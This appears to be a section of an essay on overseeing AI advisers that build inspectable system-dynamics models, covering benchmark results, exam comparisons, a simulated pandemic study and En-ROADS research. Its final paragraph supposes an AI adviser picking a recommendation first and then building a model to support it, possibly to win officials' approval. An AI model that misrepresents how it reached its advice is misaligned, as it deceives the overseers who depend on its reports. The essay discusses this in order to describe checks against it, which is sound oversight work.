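5. The AI system explains in words which loop dominates and when.

| Year | Young trees | Mature trees |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 | 3,000 |
| 10 | 1,465 | 2,822 |
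| 100 | 2,747 | 4,871 |
| 1,000 | about 850,000 | about 1.5 million |

The number of mature trees falls by about 6 percent in the first eight years because too few young trees are ready to replace those that die. After that, the number grows forever.

An overseer who knows nothing about forests can still check several things. The units should match. Multiplying the number of mature trees by the seeds per tree per year and the chance that a seed grows gives trees per year. If the AI system had multiplied the number of young trees by ten years instead of dividing, the units would be wrong. Each tree that joins the mature group must also leave the young group, and if there are no mature trees, no new trees should grow from seed.

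The run to year 1,000 ends with more than two million trees on land that started with 4,000, which shows that the model is missing a link. Nothing in it makes trees compete for light and space. Crowding isn't part of the exam question, so a faithful translation leaves it out. If the chance that a seed grows is multiplied by (1 − total trees/60,000), the forest levels off at 10,000 trees. The reinforcing loop speeds up growth for roughly sixty years, until crowding becomes the stronger influence and growth slows. A forestry agency that used the version without crowding might conclude that it could cut more trees every year without end.

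These checks miss some errors. If the model calculates how many trees mature each year by dividing the number of young trees by ten, a tenth of this year's seedlings mature within a year, which real trees cannot do. Yet the units match and no tree is lost. Testing extreme values also won't show that deer eat most of the seedlings if the model leaves out deer.

### What the BEAMS tests found

BEAMS, an initiative based at the University at Buffalo, tests how well AI systems carry out such steps. It uses sd-ai, an open-source project that connects modelling software to language models. In the simplest tests, a program makes up nonsense nouns and describes the links between them in plain sentences, for instance that more blorps lead to fewer tazzles. Only one diagram of these links is correct, and an AI system can't find it by recalling facts because the nouns are invented.

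Real topics such as pandemics allow many reasonable diagrams, so experts list the causes that any good diagram must include. An AI system fails if it leaves one out or gets its effect backwards. The table shows the lowest and highest scores among seven AI models from Google and Anthropic.

| Task | Causal diagrams | Simulation models | Discussion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turn simple sentences into links | 83–100% | 78–89% | |
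| Add links to an existing model | 63–100% | 44–89% | |
| Follow instructions, such as a minimum size | 67–89% | 33–67% | |
| Include the causes that experts require | 0–33% | 33–67% | |
| Fix errors in a model | | 0–43% | |
| Explain errors in a model | | | 71–100% |
| Explain a model's behaviour | | | 50–83% |
| Suggest steps for building a model | | | 50–100% |

The AI models were good at translating clear sentences and much worse at identifying essential causes in real systems. But BEAMS has only three tests of those causes for diagrams and three for simulation models, so a score of 33 percent means that a model passed one test. This weakness is easy to miss in the overall scores. Gemini 3.1 Pro passed none of the three diagram tests of essential causes and still scored 85 percent overall, because 24 of the 53 diagram tests are about translating sentences.

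The gap between explaining errors and fixing them is striking because both tasks used the same list of errors. Metcalf and Schoenberg suggest giving the explanations to the AI system that fixes the errors. An official might benefit more from an AI system that criticises a model than from one that corrects it, much as a single objection provided most of the benefit of debate.

In the tests of explaining behaviour, the AI system receives a finished analysis of which loops dominate and only has to report it correctly. Three of the seven models still failed half of these tests, so an overseer should look at the loop analysis itself as well as the AI system's account of it.

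Developers have since released newer models, but these do not always perform better. The older Gemini 2.5 Flash beat Gemini 3.1 Pro on both diagrams and simulation models. Metcalf and Schoenberg suggest that the most expensive models may overthink, but they have not tested this.

In a separate run of the diagram tests, *Benchmarking System Dynamics AI Assistants* (Leitch, 2026) found that when the instructions set a maximum size, AI models that companies run in the cloud added extra links 33 percent of the time, and AI models run on a local computer did so 49 percent of the time. AI models can also give links the wrong sign. A plus sign in a diagram means that two variables move in the same direction, even if both are falling. *How Well Can AI Build SD Models?* (Schoenberg, Girard and colleagues, 2025) found that GPT-4o identified every link in the tests but often got this sign wrong when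 the text described a decrease.

None of the BEAMS tests checks whether a model fits real data or leads to good policy. Schoenberg and colleagues point out that modellers have well-established ways to build confidence in a model, but that an AI-built model has not necessarily gone through any of them. Somebody has to run these checks, and repeat them when the model changes.

### Exam scores

The AI systems in the exam study received the questions with almost no other instructions. The course instructor, one of the researchers, graded their answers and compared them with those of 28 graduate students.

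| | ChatGPT 5.2 | Gemini 3 | DeepSeek | Class average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Midterm exam | 78 | 76 | 60 | 67 |
| Final exam | 72 | 76 | 67 | 59 |
| Drawing stocks and flows from each other's graphs | 80 | 60 | 13 | 91 |
| Criticising equations | 87 | 93 | 87 | 34 |

ChatGPT and Gemini beat the class average on both exams, though ten of the 31 students and AI systems did better than ChatGPT on the midterm. Çetiner and colleagues caution that two exams are too few to test for statistical significance.

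The bottom two rows matter more for oversight. The students did very well at drawing graphs, the skill that untrained people lack in the bathtub tests. The AI systems lost marks largely because they described the curve in words instead of drawing it, though most of their descriptions were reasonable. The AI systems scored more than twice as high as the students on criticising equations. That result comes from only one question, but it fits the BEAMS finding that AI systems explain errors well. An overseer who has taken such a course may still need help finding faults in a model.

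### AI advisers in a simulated epidemic

An AI adviser can also use a model that people have written for it. In *Coordinated Pandemic Control with Large Language Model Agents as Policymaking Assistants*, Shi, Guo and colleagues (2026) assigned an AI agent to each of five US states and simulated COVID-19 from April to December 2020. Their epidemic model moves people between six groups: susceptible, exposed, infectious, quarantined, recovered and dead.

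The agents worked mainly by changing when people travelled. If 80,000 people travelled from one state to another over eight weeks, the receiving state's agent could admit 5,000 in the first week and 15,000 in the fourth, but the total had to stay at 80,000. Under the agents' policies, the simulation had 25.7 percent fewer infections and 34.0 percent fewer deaths than the real record. (The paper's abstract gives 39.0 and 27.0 percent, also as totals across states.) The agents did best in Mississippi and Texas, where real restrictions had been looser. The epidemic slowed but did not stop, because each infected person still infected more than one other on average.

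A travel rule based on expert judgement also beat the real record, though by less than the agents did, and random timing did worse. The comparison with the expert rule is better evidence of the agents' skill than the comparison with history, because the agents and the rule ran in the same simulator and any error in it affected both.

The agents could also make things worse. In another version, each agent could halve the number of travellers arriving from one risky state, and those turned away went elsewhere. Infections fell by more than half in three states but rose by more than 10 percent in Arizona and Virginia.

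Shi and colleagues published their equations, so anyone can apply the standard checks. The equations account for everyone, since each person who leaves one group or state arrives in another. But the travel data count visitors, and the equations add each visitor to the population of the state they enter, with no separate term for the trip home.

The results for Virginia also need explaining, because infections fell by only about 10 percent while deaths fell by about 40 percent, and changing when people travel can't make the disease less deadly. Part of the reason may be that the study counts only confirmed cases as infections, but people with unconfirmed infections can also die in the model.

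A rough calculation gives a much smaller benefit from delaying travellers than the model's 25.7 percent cut. Suppose a state has 10,000 infectious people, the number grows by 10 percent a week, and travellers bring in 100 more at the start of each week. After six weeks, about 18,560 people are infectious. If all 600 travellers arrive in the last three weeks instead, the figure is about 18,440, less than 1 percent lower. The delay would help more if it were repeated or if the state had few infections of its own, but an official should still ask which part of the model makes a change in timing have such a large effect.

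For the benefit to be real, several things would have to be true:

- Travel would have to affect infections as strongly as it does in the model. The researchers fitted the model to cases, deaths and recoveries from the same months, which shows that it can reproduce 2020 but not that it can predict a different 2020.
- Officials would have to know what the agents knew, including how many people were infected but not yet infectious and how many would travel over the next six weeks.
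- States would have to be able to enforce weekly travel limits, and people would have to obey them.
- People at home would have to stay as careful as before when cases fell.

*Simulate, Reason, Decide* (Yang, Li and Rodríguez, 2026) proposes a way to test such assumptions. An epidemic model may predict that closing schools lowers the peak in infections without showing whether this is because children infect each other less or because families travel less. The paper's system, MechSim, changes one assumption at a time, reruns the model and compares the average results. It then checks the AI system's explanation against these runs, the model's structure and published research. Yang and colleagues report that this improved both explanations and decisions. In their policy tests, however, the right answer came from another simulator, so the method can show that an explanation is true of a model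 but not that the model is realistic.

### What people learn from En-ROADS

Giving an official a model helps only if using it improves their judgement. The best-studied example is En-ROADS, a climate-policy simulator from Climate Interactive and its research partners. Users can change settings such as a carbon price, see the projected warming for 2100 in less than a second, and examine the equations.

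*The Climate Action Simulation* (Rooney-Varga, Kapmeier and colleagues, 2020) evaluates a role-play in which participants negotiate climate policy and enter their decisions into the En-ROADS simulator. Two of the researchers, from Climate Interactive and MIT, had helped develop En-ROADS. The researchers matched surveys from before and after the event for 173 of 344 participants. Average worry about climate change rose from 3.06 to 3.27 on a scale with a maximum of 4, and belief that new technology would solve the problem fell slightly.

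Only about 30 MIT business students answered the two questions about accumulation. The first was whether carbon dioxide levels would stabilise if emissions did, and everyone answered it correctly even before the role-play. The second was whether levels would stabilise if emissions fell dramatically. The share who agreed dropped from 73 to 50 percent after the role-play, which the researchers count as learning. But the second question is ambiguous, because emissions were about twice the rate of removal, so a dramatic cut might well be enough to stabilise levels.

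The sessions opened with a baseline of 4.2 °C of warming by 2100, which the simulator's developers had calibrated partly to the now retired RCP8.5. Some of the participants' added worry may therefore have come from an exaggerated baseline.

Larger studies also found gains. *Combining role-play with interactive simulation to motivate informed climate action* surveyed more than 2,000 people in eight countries who had used a related simulator, and found that they gained knowledge, urgency and hope. Rooney-Varga, Coleman and colleagues (2025) studied more than 1,200 participants in the En-ROADS role-play. According to Climate Interactive's *New Study* (2025), the participants better understood which actions matter most, and many said months later that the experience had led them to act.

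This is reasonable evidence that the events teach facts and motivate people, but weak evidence about whether they help people tell good advice from bad. That is a different skill, and someone can learn more and become overconfident at the same time. Surveys before and after an event also can't separate the simulator's effect from that of the briefing and discussion.

For other simulators, *Effects of structural transparency in system dynamics simulators on performance and understanding* (2015) reports that letting people try out decisions in advance had improved their understanding and results, but only to a limited degree. Earlier experiments were inconclusive about whether showing people the model's inner structure also helps. Kapmeier, Jones and Sterman (2026), in *Designing for impact*, still list the effect of transparency on learning as a hypothesis for future research.

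Users also can't tell by changing the settings whether the simulator is right. Climate Interactive's *En-ROADS Technical Reference* reports that En-ROADS's results differ from those of larger models about as much as those models' results differ from one another. It adds that these comparisons are not fully independent tests, because the developers use other models' projections to check whether their own are plausible. The larger models typically assign lower net emissions to bioenergy than En-ROADS does, so an official's opinion of burning wood could depend on which model they used.

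### What a readable model can leave out

The main objection to inspectable models is that omissions are hard to spot by reading them. Economists can read all of DICE and still disagree about its damage function. An AI system may also leave out things that few people write about. Schoenberg and colleagues warn that training data from the web contain little from children, older adults, indigenous societies and places with poor internet access. In the groundwater case, farmers who drill illegal wells are unlikely to describe them online, so an AI system might build a model of the pumping cap in which everyone obeys it.

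Defenders of inspectable models can reply that an AI system's hidden reasoning may leave out the same wells, and then nobody can see the gap or measure its effect. With a model, a local hydrologist who knows about the wells can add them and run it again. This is a good reason to prefer advice that comes with a model, provided the hydrologist gets to see the model. It doesn't justify trusting a model just because its diagram is clear.

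Large models are also hard to read. In Leitch's tests of error fixing, the prompts that contained the full model were 80,000 to 146,000 tokens (the word fragments that language models process), about the length of a book. Officials would need specialists or a second AI system to read such a model for them, and would then have to judge that reader's work.

The adviser's recommendation may also not have come from the model it provides. An AI system could choose the pumping cap first and then build a model that supports it, especially if its developers had trained it on officials' approval. An official can require somebody else to run the model and confirm that it gives the same recommendation. Fisheries scientists test harvest rules against several rival models, and the official can likewise ask the adviser for several and have the hydrologist add the illegal wells to each.
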